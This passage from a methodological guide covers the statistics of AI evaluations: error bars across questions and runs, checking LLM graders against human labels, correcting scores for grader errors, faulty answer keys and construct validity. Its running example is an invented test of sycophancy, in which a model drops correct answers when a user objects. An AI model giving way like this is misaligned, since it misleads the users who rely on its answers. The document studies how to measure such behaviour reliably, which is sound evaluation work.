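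The variance of a single result is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose that 0.10 of it lies between items, because the model gives way much more readily on some facts than on others, and 0.06 lies within items, because its reply to the same objection varies from run to run. If the makers run every item *K* times and average the results, the squared standard errors are, following Miller's analysis:

- for the wider population, (0.10 + 0.06/*K*)/200
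- for the fixed set of questions, (0.06/*K*)/200

| Standard error, in points | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider population | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| These 200 questions | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

Extra runs measure the model's behavior on these 200 questions more precisely, so the error for the fixed set can shrink toward zero. Only new questions reduce the error that comes from which questions the makers happened to draw. If the 200 include too many facts on which the model's answers vary, every run will include too many. Running 86 more questions once each would lower the standard error for the wider population to 2.4 points, the same level that the five-run design reaches with 800 extra conversations.

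The makers need more than one run to separate the variance within items from the variance between them. With five runs, they can calculate the variance of each question's five results (using the usual correction for a small sample) and average it over the questions, which gives the within-item variance of 0.06. The variance of the questions' average scores would be 0.112. This includes a fifth of the within-item variance, or 0.012, and subtracting that leaves the between-item variance of 0.10.

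One easy mistake is to treat the 1,000 conversations as 1,000 independent items, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 2.4. Another is to run the test several times and use the spread of the results as the error bar. That spread would be about 1.7 points, which is correct for the fixed set but too small if the result is meant to apply beyond that set. Wang notes that researchers have sometimes used this spread as their only measure of noise.

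The interval for the wider population also assumes that the items are a random sample from that population. The makers of the invented test drew their items at random from a bank, so they can generalise to that bank. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark makers do not use random sampling. Without it, the population is imaginary and it is hard to say what the interval covers.

### The mixed-model method

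Keller and colleagues propose estimating both kinds of accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple version is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The analysis estimates the abilities and treats the difficulties as random draws from some distribution, usually a bell curve. That distribution represents the wider population of questions, including those that nobody has written.

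They applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. According to NIST's summary, the methods gave similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond but quite different intervals. The usual formula's intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy. They were valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's were narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reader could be confident that one model had done better on these questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

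The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their performance varied less between runs but more between questions. New questions would therefore do more to make the score precise on the table task than on the logic task, where extra runs would help more. On GPQA-Diamond, the question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

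The narrower intervals require extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. The analysis includes some ways to check these assumptions, but an evaluator with one model and a few dozen unusual questions would have little data to check them with. The simple formula is probably safer in that case.

### Comparisons, clusters and small samples

When two scores come from the same items, the standard error of their difference should be calculated from the difference on each item. The plan for the invented test uses the same questions to compare the objection with a neutral request to check. Suppose the model drops 40 answers after the objection and 20 after the request, and 15 questions are in both groups. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the 10-point difference. The question-by-question calculation gives 2.6, because the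 model tends to drop its answers to the same questions in both conditions, and that shared variation cancels. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points. The result just meets the makers' prediction of at least 10, but the true difference could easily be smaller.

Repeated runs are more useful when two models are compared on the same questions. Wang measured the noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that prediction noise is usually most of the noise that remains after the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who ignores the pairing and uses one run needs a gap of about 11 points to count two typical models as different. Pairing the results and averaging over many runs reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

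All these formulas assume that items are independent, but items often come in clusters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several questions about it. Miller found that accounting for this clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

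Rewordings of the same question also form a cluster. If the invented test had used 40 facts, each in five wordings, and the model always treated the five alike, the makers would have only 40 independent items and a standard error of 6.3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling. The analysis repeatedly draws whole questions at random, along with all their rewordings, recalculates the result each time, and uses the spread of those results as the error.

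The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow when a test has few items. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it when there are many items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests. If a model drops none of 20 answers, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

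Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula included in a standard software library. For a result of 0 in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 16%. For the invented test's 40 in 200, it runs from 15.0% to 26.1%, nearly the same as the simple interval. When small tests also have clusters, even Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow, so Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

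### Stability in AI agents

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, so a small variation early on can change everything that follows. The most thorough study of this is Princeton's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The published version has 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated consistency.

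The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times without changes, then with five rewordings of the instructions, with tools that failed at random, and with changes to details such as date formats and data field names. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation had to come from sources such as rounding errors and the load on the companies' servers.

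Each task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. With only five runs, chance can inflate the score. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but would score 0.2 on average.

All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Overall reliability here is an average of consistency, robustness to changes, and how well agents' stated confidence matched their success. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but they differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions. This is odd, since one would expect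 broken tools to be the harder problem.

The study used only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software. With 26 τ-bench tasks, a 70% success rate on a single run has a standard error of about 9 points, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The general finding that accuracy improved faster than consistency is more convincing than any one model's ranking.

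The Princeton comment explains why an average doesn't show this. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one fails on the same 30% of tasks every time while the other fails on different tasks each time. In the first case, all the variance is between tasks, so the owner can learn which tasks not to give the agent. In the second, the variance may be entirely within tasks, so the owner can't predict which ones the agent will fail.

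### Faults of the instrument and facts about the model

Some instability is a flaw in the test that evaluators should fix, and some is a finding they should report. Evaluators can decide which it is by asking whether people using the model would encounter the same variation.

Randomness at the settings people ordinarily use is part of the model's behavior. If the invented model gives way on a question in one test conversation out of five, it will do so just as often with its users. The makers should average over runs to get a precise rate, but also report how many questions the model always, sometimes and never gets wrong after an objection. Sensitivity to natural differences in wording is also part of the model's behavior, but the test is flawed if the makers use a single wording and make a claim about objections in general.

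Other variation comes only from the test. The grader may give two different verdicts on the same saved reply, a rewording may accidentally change the right answer, or the model may be unable to produce the answer format reliably. Having too few items is also a fault in the test, although the differences between items are real. Apparent differences between agents need checking too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that dividing up the variance can show that one agent's lead is really an interaction between agent and task, meaning that the agent is better at some of the tasks but not overall.

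Evaluators can check the whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, which compares two samples of replies from one model. There is no true difference between the samples, so if an analysis at the 5% level finds one in much more than 5% of such comparisons, either its error bars are too small or something other than the model is changing between the samples.

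Companies can update a model without changing its name, so a test that gives 20% in March and 27% in June may be correct both times. Evaluators may be able to find out whether the model or the measurement changed if they record the exact version and date, and keep the old replies so that they can grade them again.

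## Testing the grader and the answer key

Repeating a test doesn't expose mistakes that the grader makes every time. To find them, the test's makers have to compare the grader's verdicts with verdicts from another source, usually people.

### Comparing the grader with people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. A simple random sample often contains too few of the cases that matter. If a model gives in during 2% of conversations, 50 random replies will include about one such case, which is too few to show whether the grader catches them. The evaluation's makers need to add replies from settings where the model gives in more often, and to record how they chose them.

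In the invented test, the makers might take all 40 replies that the grader counted as giving way, add 40 chosen at random from the other 160, and shuffle the 80 together. Three people label every reply from written instructions, without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's labels. The makers then measure how well the three agree. If the labelers often disagree, the makers need to define the category more clearly before they can judge the grader. Otherwise, the makers treat the majority label as correct and compare the grader's verdicts with it.

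Suppose the majority finds that the model gave way in 32 of the 40 flagged replies and in 1 of the 40 others. In these raw counts, the grader caught 32 of 33 cases, or 97%. But each of the 40 others represents four replies in the full test, so the one miss represents about four. The better estimate is 32 of 36, or 89%.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of replies on which two labellers give the same verdict. This percentage can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. Suppose the makers test a second invented model, which seldom gives way, and people label all 200 of its replies.

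| | People: gave way | People: held firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: gave way | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Grader: held firm | 8 | 187 | 195 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the people on 189 of the 200 replies, or 94.5%, but it misses eight of the ten that did not hold firm. A program that always answered "held firm" would score higher, at 95%.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

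κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept the same totals but assigned verdicts at random. Here it is (5/200 × 10/200) + (195/200 × 190/200) = 0.9275, so kappa is only 0.24.

Krippendorff's alpha, which has nothing to do with Cronbach's, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

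To get the expected disagreement, the makers pool everyone's labels and calculate how often two labels drawn at random would differ. In the table, the observed disagreement is 5.5% and the expected disagreement is 7.2%, so alpha is also 0.24. Alpha is the more flexible of the two because it works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

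Kappa and alpha both depend on how common the outcome is. A grader that catches 90% of real cases and correctly clears 95% of the rest has a kappa of 0.85 if half of a model's replies are real cases, but 0.61 if only 5% are. The same grader would therefore pass a fixed mark of 0.7 for one model and fail it for another. Neither measure shows whether the grader's mistakes push the score up or down, so the evaluation's makers need to count false alarms and missed cases separately.

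### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the grader catches. Specificity is the share of the remaining replies that it clears. In the table above, sensitivity is 2/10, or 0.20, and specificity is 187/190, or 0.98.

The rate that the grader reports has two parts, the real cases it catches and the false alarms it raises:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

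Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 20% is corrected to 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%, and an observed rate of 8% to 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%. The correction is proportionally much larger at the low rate because nearly all the replies are then negatives that the grader could wrongly flag, and more than half of the flagged replies are false alarms. When the true rate is above one third, the same grader flags too few replies.

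The two error rates are themselves estimates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry their uncertainty into the result. Leaving aside a small-sample adjustment, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate in *n* test replies, *θ* is the corrected rate, *s*₁ is the sensitivity that the makers estimated from *m*₁ real cases, and *s*₀ is the specificity that they estimated from *m*₀ other replies. The table applies this to the invented test.

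| | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 17.6% | 11.1% to 24.2% |
| Corrected, with error rates from 100 labelled replies of each kind | 17.6% | 9.8% to 25.5% |

The narrowest interval in the table doesn't account for the grader's errors. With the same 200 labels, an observed rate of 8% gives an interval from 0% to about 10%. A model that never gave way would still have an observed rate of about 5%, so the makers couldn't rule out that every flag was a false alarm.

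Lee and colleagues also ask whether people should grade the test themselves. For the invented test they should, because if people used their 200 labels on the 200 test replies, the standard error would be 2.7 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected score. The automated grader helps when there are far more replies than people can read. With tens of thousands of replies and the same 200 labels, the corrected score's standard error would fall to about 2.2 points.

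The grader also has to be accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before the corrected score can beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

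*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different peer reviews were similar, because the 65,704 pairs were too many for people to label. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval for the rate of similar pairs, corrected for these errors, the researchers recalculated it 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and redrawing both error rates.

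### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a grader that is barely better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by nearly seven points.

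A subtler failure occurs when the grader's error rates differ between the labelled sample and the test, or between two models being compared. Suppose two models both have an observed rate of 20%, but the grader's specificity is 0.95 on one model's replies and 0.88 on the other's. With a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, the corrected rates are 17.6% and 10.3%. If the makers used the grader's error rates on the first model's replies to correct both results, they would report 17.6% for both models.

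Language models used as graders may well behave like this. Many evaluators suspect them of favouring long answers and answers from models in their own family. Lee and colleagues list length and style among the features that can influence a verdict. Land (2026) analysed 114 models on seven benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* and found that reward models (models trained to score answers as people would) were better at stylistic preferences than at factual knowledge.

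The makers can look for such habits in their own grader with a few inexpensive checks:

- Grade the same saved replies several times. A grader that often changes its mind is inconsistent, and taking the majority of several verdicts will help.
- Add sentences with no content to some saved replies and grade them again. If more verdicts change than on unaltered replies, and mostly in one direction, length is affecting the grader. A majority vote won't remove this.
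- Compare the grader with people separately for each family of models, including the grader's own.

A grader's result is especially hard to correct when it reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. On one batch it reported no failures at all. Nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate from that 0% alone, because a grader that never flags anything would report 0% whatever the true rate was. People need to label some of the replies before anyone can interpret the figure.

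### When people disagree

All of this treats the human label as the truth, but competent people sometimes disagree about what the label should be. In a study of physics benchmarks described below, two reviewers independently classified 196 rejected answers by what had gone wrong, and they disagreed on 56 (29%). Two other projects had people relabel images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For 14% of the images, the two projects disagreed on whether the original label was right.

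For items like these, a single "correct" verdict makes the score look more exact than it is. In the invented test, if the three labellers split on 10 of the 200 replies, the makers could report the rate twice, once counting all ten as giving way and once counting none. The two rates would differ by 5 percentage points, about as much as many reported differences between models.

### Wrong answer keys

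Many tests compare answers with a key. An error in the key, like an error by the grader, can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Land points out that benchmark makers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy their incorrect labels.

Errors in an answer key tend to be more common among the items that look hardest. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared 66 image classifiers with the human relabelling of ImageNet. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but the figure was 61% among the 1,892 images where every classifier disagreed with the original label. Developers often build harder benchmarks by keeping only the items that current models fail, which selects for bad labels as well as hard images. The effect on scores can still be small. When Guo rescored models on part of one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by only about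 one percentage point, though some of the top ten models moved by up to two places in the ranking.

The effect was much larger in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists examined all 250 answers that the original graders had rejected. They attributed 143 rejections to a faulty question or key, 95 to the grader, and only 12 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent expression √6*P*/18.

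In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found wrong answer keys for previously unpublished problems. They collected 50 research-level calculations in theoretical physics from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. To avoid relying on a language model as grader, they asked for numerical answers where possible and supplied specific values for problems that would normally end in a formula.

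The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more. When Chandra and colleagues rechecked these cases with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, the agent's answers to these problems were all right. If uncorrected, each mistake would have lowered the agent's score by 2 percentage points.

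After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify a convention, and widened the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used. The only problem that no agent solved required a differential equation to fit a curve. The intended solution used fractional derivatives and time delays, which they concede might seem unfair.

### Why both kinds of verdict need rechecking

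People naturally recheck answers that look surprising. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking answers marked wrong, but don't mention rechecking those marked right. The 98% score is still unlikely to be far off, because a wrong answer could match a wrong key only if the agent and the expert had made the same mistake, and the numbers are hard to guess. They could have shared a mistake, though, because some of the experts used AI tools to solve their own problems and many problems adapt a published calculation.

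In other tests, a one-sided recheck can greatly distort the result, even if every correction is right. Suppose the grader in the invented test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Its 40 flagged replies would include about 8 false alarms, and the other 160 would include about 4 real cases it missed. The table shows what the makers would report on average if they rechecked different groups of replies and corrected every error they found.

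| Verdicts that the makers recheck | Rate they report |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Only "gave way" | 15.9% |
| Only "held firm" | 21.8% |
| Both | 17.6% |

Only the last figure is right. Rechecking only the "held firm" verdicts makes the score less accurate than no recheck at all.

Ansari and colleagues' four reviews were one-sided. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the graders had accepted answers to 104 of 202 questions and rejected 98. The reviewers checked only the questions with rejected answers and dropped 86 of them as faulty. This alone would raise the acceptance rate in that run from 51% to 90%. In separate runs, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The reviewers could also see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them more likely to judge a question faulty.

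Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly, so these weren't simply the questions it had failed. Their other two benchmarks support their case better, because the experts reviewed every question they took on, whatever the grader's verdict, and repaired faulty questions where they could. On one, CMT-Benchmark, the model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. It seems clear that the original scores were much too low, but the exact corrected figures from the one-sided reviews are less reliable.

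Letting models choose which items to review creates a similar imbalance. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which concerns choosing the right dictionary meaning of a word in context, used a panel of models to find doubtful labels among 4,917 items and sent only those to experts. Of the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 and lost it on 5. The experts decided independently, and the method saved them much work, but they would not have seen any wrong label that the models agreed with.

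Disagreement between models and the answer key is a good reason to check the key, but it doesn't prove the key wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed one of its wrong options twice.

A fairer recheck mixes items from both groups and hides the original verdicts. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, comes close to this. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and a random 60 that all twelve had solved. The auditor could not see which group a question came from or how any model had answered, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, upheld 125 of the auditor's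 136 objections. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

In that design, the second reviewer checked only the auditor's objections, so it could withdraw a false one but couldn't add one the auditor had missed. An AI auditor may also share the tested models' mistakes. Guo found that two AI judges estimated that 4.0% of the labels in another image benchmark were wrong, while a human annotator estimated 10%.

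The makers of the invented test can use their 80 shuffled replies for a blind recheck, but they would need to label more of the replies that the grader cleared. One miss in a sample of 40 cleared replies is consistent with anything from about 1 to 21 misses among all 160.

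## Testing whether scores reflect the quality they are named after

Even with an error-free grader and repeatable scores, a test may not measure the quality it is named after. In the invented test, the model might drop 40 correct answers because it tends to please users, because it was never sure of those facts, or because it treats any second message as a sign of a mistake. These explanations predict different results in other situations, so the test's makers can check which one fits best.

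| Test | What should happen if the test measures sycophancy | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | A model with orders to agree with users drops nearly every answer | The instrument misses the behaviour even when it is plainly there |
| Negative control | The model keeps its answers when the user doesn't object | The score includes changes that have nothing to do with the user's view |
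| Known groups | A version that users called a flatterer drops more answers than the version before it | The test misses the difference that users noticed |
| Convergent | Models that do badly here also do badly on a different sycophancy test | One of the tests has the wrong name, or is too unreliable |
| Discriminant | Scores have little to do with general capability | The test may be measuring capability |
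| Criterion | Scores go with how often models drop correct answers in real conversations | The score is a poor guide to ordinary use |
| Measurement invariance | Equally sycophantic models get equal scores in any language and from any developer | Comparisons between languages or developers are unsafe |

### Controls and known groups

Controls are cases where the makers already know what result the instrument should give. For a positive control, they could instruct the model to always accept the user's opinion. If the instrument then records the model dropping 190 of its 200 answers, it can evidently detect when the model gives in to the user. If it records only 90, either the model ignored the instruction or the instrument misses many cases, and the makers could probably tell which by reading some of the replies.

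For a negative control, the user's second message could be "Thanks, could you give me that answer again in one sentence?" If the answer changes in 6 of 200 conversations, about 3 points of any score may be ordinary variation between replies. The neutral request in the makers' plan, "Please check your answer", doesn't isolate this variation because it hints at doubt.

The makers should also include some conversations in which the model starts with a wrong answer and the user corrects it with good evidence. A model that rejected every correction would get a perfect score of 0% on the invented test, and a reader could mistake its failure to respond to evidence for independence.

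A strong positive control, such as a model instructed to agree, is easy to pass. Passing it doesn't show that the test can tell a slightly sycophantic model from a moderately sycophantic one. The makers would have better evidence if they tried several instructions of increasing strength and the number of dropped answers rose at each step.

A test can also be checked on known groups, which are models already expected to differ in the quality, without artificial instructions. If a developer withdrew one version of a model after complaints about flattery, that version should drop more answers than its predecessor. Two versions of one model differ in fewer ways than models from two companies, but they still differ in more than flattery, so finding the expected difference once is weak evidence that the test is valid. If the difference doesn't appear, the test may still be valid, because the users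 may have been complaining about compliments, which the invented test doesn't cover.

### Agreement with similar tests and separation from others

Convergent and discriminant tests are more demanding when researchers predict the size of each correlation in advance. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* (Austin et al., 2025) describes how another team did this for a questionnaire on truthful communication. The team chose 32 other measures, predicted the questionnaire's correlation with each, and then gave all of them to 525 people. The correlation with a measure of honesty was .61 (predicted .58), with openness .00 (predicted .10), and with habitual bullshitting −.45 (predicted −.48).

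Austin et al. write that researchers seldom write down beforehand which correlations they expect, and more often look over the correlations afterwards and declare them consistent with their expectations. They also found that ChatGPT and Gemini predicted such correlations about as accurately as human experts, across nine scales. ChatGPT was less dependable when they asked it to suggest 32 measures to compare against. Eight of its suggestions were faulty, including two measures that didn't seem to exist. Psychologists can base their predictions on decades of earlier correlations, but there are far fewer to draw on for AI models.

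Suppose the makers of the invented test give it to 12 models and score each on the share of correct answers it keeps, so a high score means little sycophancy. The scores correlate 0.80 with a second sycophancy test, which looks like good convergent evidence. But they also correlate 0.75 with a measure of general capability, so the test appears to lack discriminant validity.

The makers can estimate the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* models by converting it to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.80, *z* is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.33, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.45 to 1.75. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94. The interval for the correlation with capability runs from 0.31 to 0.93. These intervals are nearly the same, so the makers can't tell whether the test is more closely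 related to sycophancy or to capability.

They could also ask whether the two sycophancy tests still agree once capability is taken out. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √[(1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)]

If the second test also correlates 0.75 with capability, this comes to 0.54, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.86, so the two tests may share a good deal besides capability or nothing at all. Under the same assumption, a gap as small as the one between 0.80 and 0.75 would need about 250 unrelated models to reach statistical significance, and that many probably don't exist.

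### Changing one model on purpose

The test's makers can learn much more by changing one model and measuring how its score changes. They could make three copies of the model and give each the same amount of extra training. One copy trains on neutral text, another on conversations in which an assistant praises weak essays and adopts the user's political opinions, and the third on facts and reasoning problems. The invented figures below show the scores expected under each interpretation of the test.

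| Extra training | Capability score | Answers dropped, if the test measures sycophancy | Answers dropped, if it measures capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 70 | About 40 of 200 | About 40 of 200 |
| Flattery | 70 | About 90 | About 40 |
| Facts and reasoning | 78 | About 40 | About 20 |

A rise from 40 to 90 out of 200 is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points even if the makers ignore that the copies answer the same questions. So 200 questions are plenty here. But 12 models were far too few for the correlations, because each model is a single data point no matter how many questions it answers.

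The flattery training must not contain factual questions followed by objections, or it would directly teach the copy to fail the test. The makers can use only questions that all three copies answer correctly, because each copy must start from a correct answer. Flattery training might also make a model less sure of its facts. If the flattery-trained copy also abandons many more of its answers after "Please check your answer", the training has changed more than the makers intended.

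A clean result would show that the invented test responds to sycophancy, but not that sycophancy explains the differences among the original 12 models. Those models might be about equally sycophantic and differ mainly in factual knowledge. If so, the test would be sound for tracking changes in one model but misleading for ranking different models.

### Why capability and size keep turning up

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to deal with a similar problem statistically. Psychologists often analyse a set of tests with a factor model:

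*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is one model's list of benchmark scores, *f* is its levels on a few unobserved factors, *L* is how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and *e* is the error specific to each benchmark. If the factors are real capabilities, benchmarks that test the same skill should depend on the same factor.

In earlier studies that Kearns reviews, one factor tended to dominate the others. An analysis of 29 language models found a "comprehension" factor that correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the values set during training). Another analysis, of 591 models, found a factor behind every benchmark. This factor, named "Artificial General Ability", accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

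Kearns suspects that these factors mostly reflect model size. Factor analysis identifies the factors that best explain why scores rise and fall together. Larger AI models do better on nearly every benchmark, so it will pick up size even though size is not an input. Psychologists rarely have this problem, because people have no known design parameter that predicts most of their test results. Principal component analysis, which computer scientists have used for the same purpose, has the same problem. It also has no error term, so the quirks of particular benchmarks end up in the capability estimates.

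Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model in which an AI model's size is a cause of its capabilities. Each capability is a multiple of the logarithm of size, plus a remainder that size doesn't explain, so models of the same size can differ in capability. The capabilities then produce the benchmark scores, with a separate error for each benchmark, so equally capable models can still score differently.

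Kearns also rescales the scores, because accuracy can't rise above 1 or (on average) fall below the guessing rate. If *b* is the accuracy and *c* the guessing rate, the analysis uses log[(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *b*)], with some constants. On a question with two options, an accuracy of 0.75 becomes 0 and an accuracy of 0.95 becomes 2.2.

In an ordinary factor model of 4,395 open models' raw scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, which takes model size into account, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning (as in spotting sarcasm), and the third as keeping track of many steps, which appears mostly in the largest models. The structured model did better than the same model without size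 on two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but measures of fit alone slightly favoured the version without size.

Kearns then hid each task in turn and used the estimated capabilities to predict the scores of the highest-scoring fifth of models on it. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of the average gap between the two came from a single task.

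The results don't support the claim that the general factor is merely size. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the dominant factor still disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling, rather than the size term, therefore seems to have removed it. Allowing for size also reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the models had a lot in common that parameter counts don't capture. Training data is an obvious candidate. The makers of the invented test therefore couldn't rule out general capability just by comparing models of the same size.

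### Validity without a right answer

The invented test has an answer key, but many questions people ask language models don't, such as whether a policy is worth its cost. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) borrows a method from economists who estimate the value of things that nobody sells, like a clean river. They ask people how they would vote on a policy that would raise their taxes. The economists can't look up the true value, but they can check whether the answers change when they should.

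Alexander and Kling took a published survey about water quality in three American river basins and gave it to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had to advise a household of four with a stated income and finish with a yes or no vote. Each model voted ten times on every combination of nine policies, ten annual taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three incomes, for a total of 16,200 votes across the six models. Alexander and Kling defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. After an exploratory round, they recorded their predictions for the remaining tests before running them.

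Failures are easier to interpret when the model acts as an adviser. A person who would pay less for a better policy may be confused or tired, but an adviser who tells a household to pay less for one is giving wrong advice.

The most basic prediction is that support falls as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, even when a household with an income of $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Support from the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, fell to 0% and 8%, respectively.

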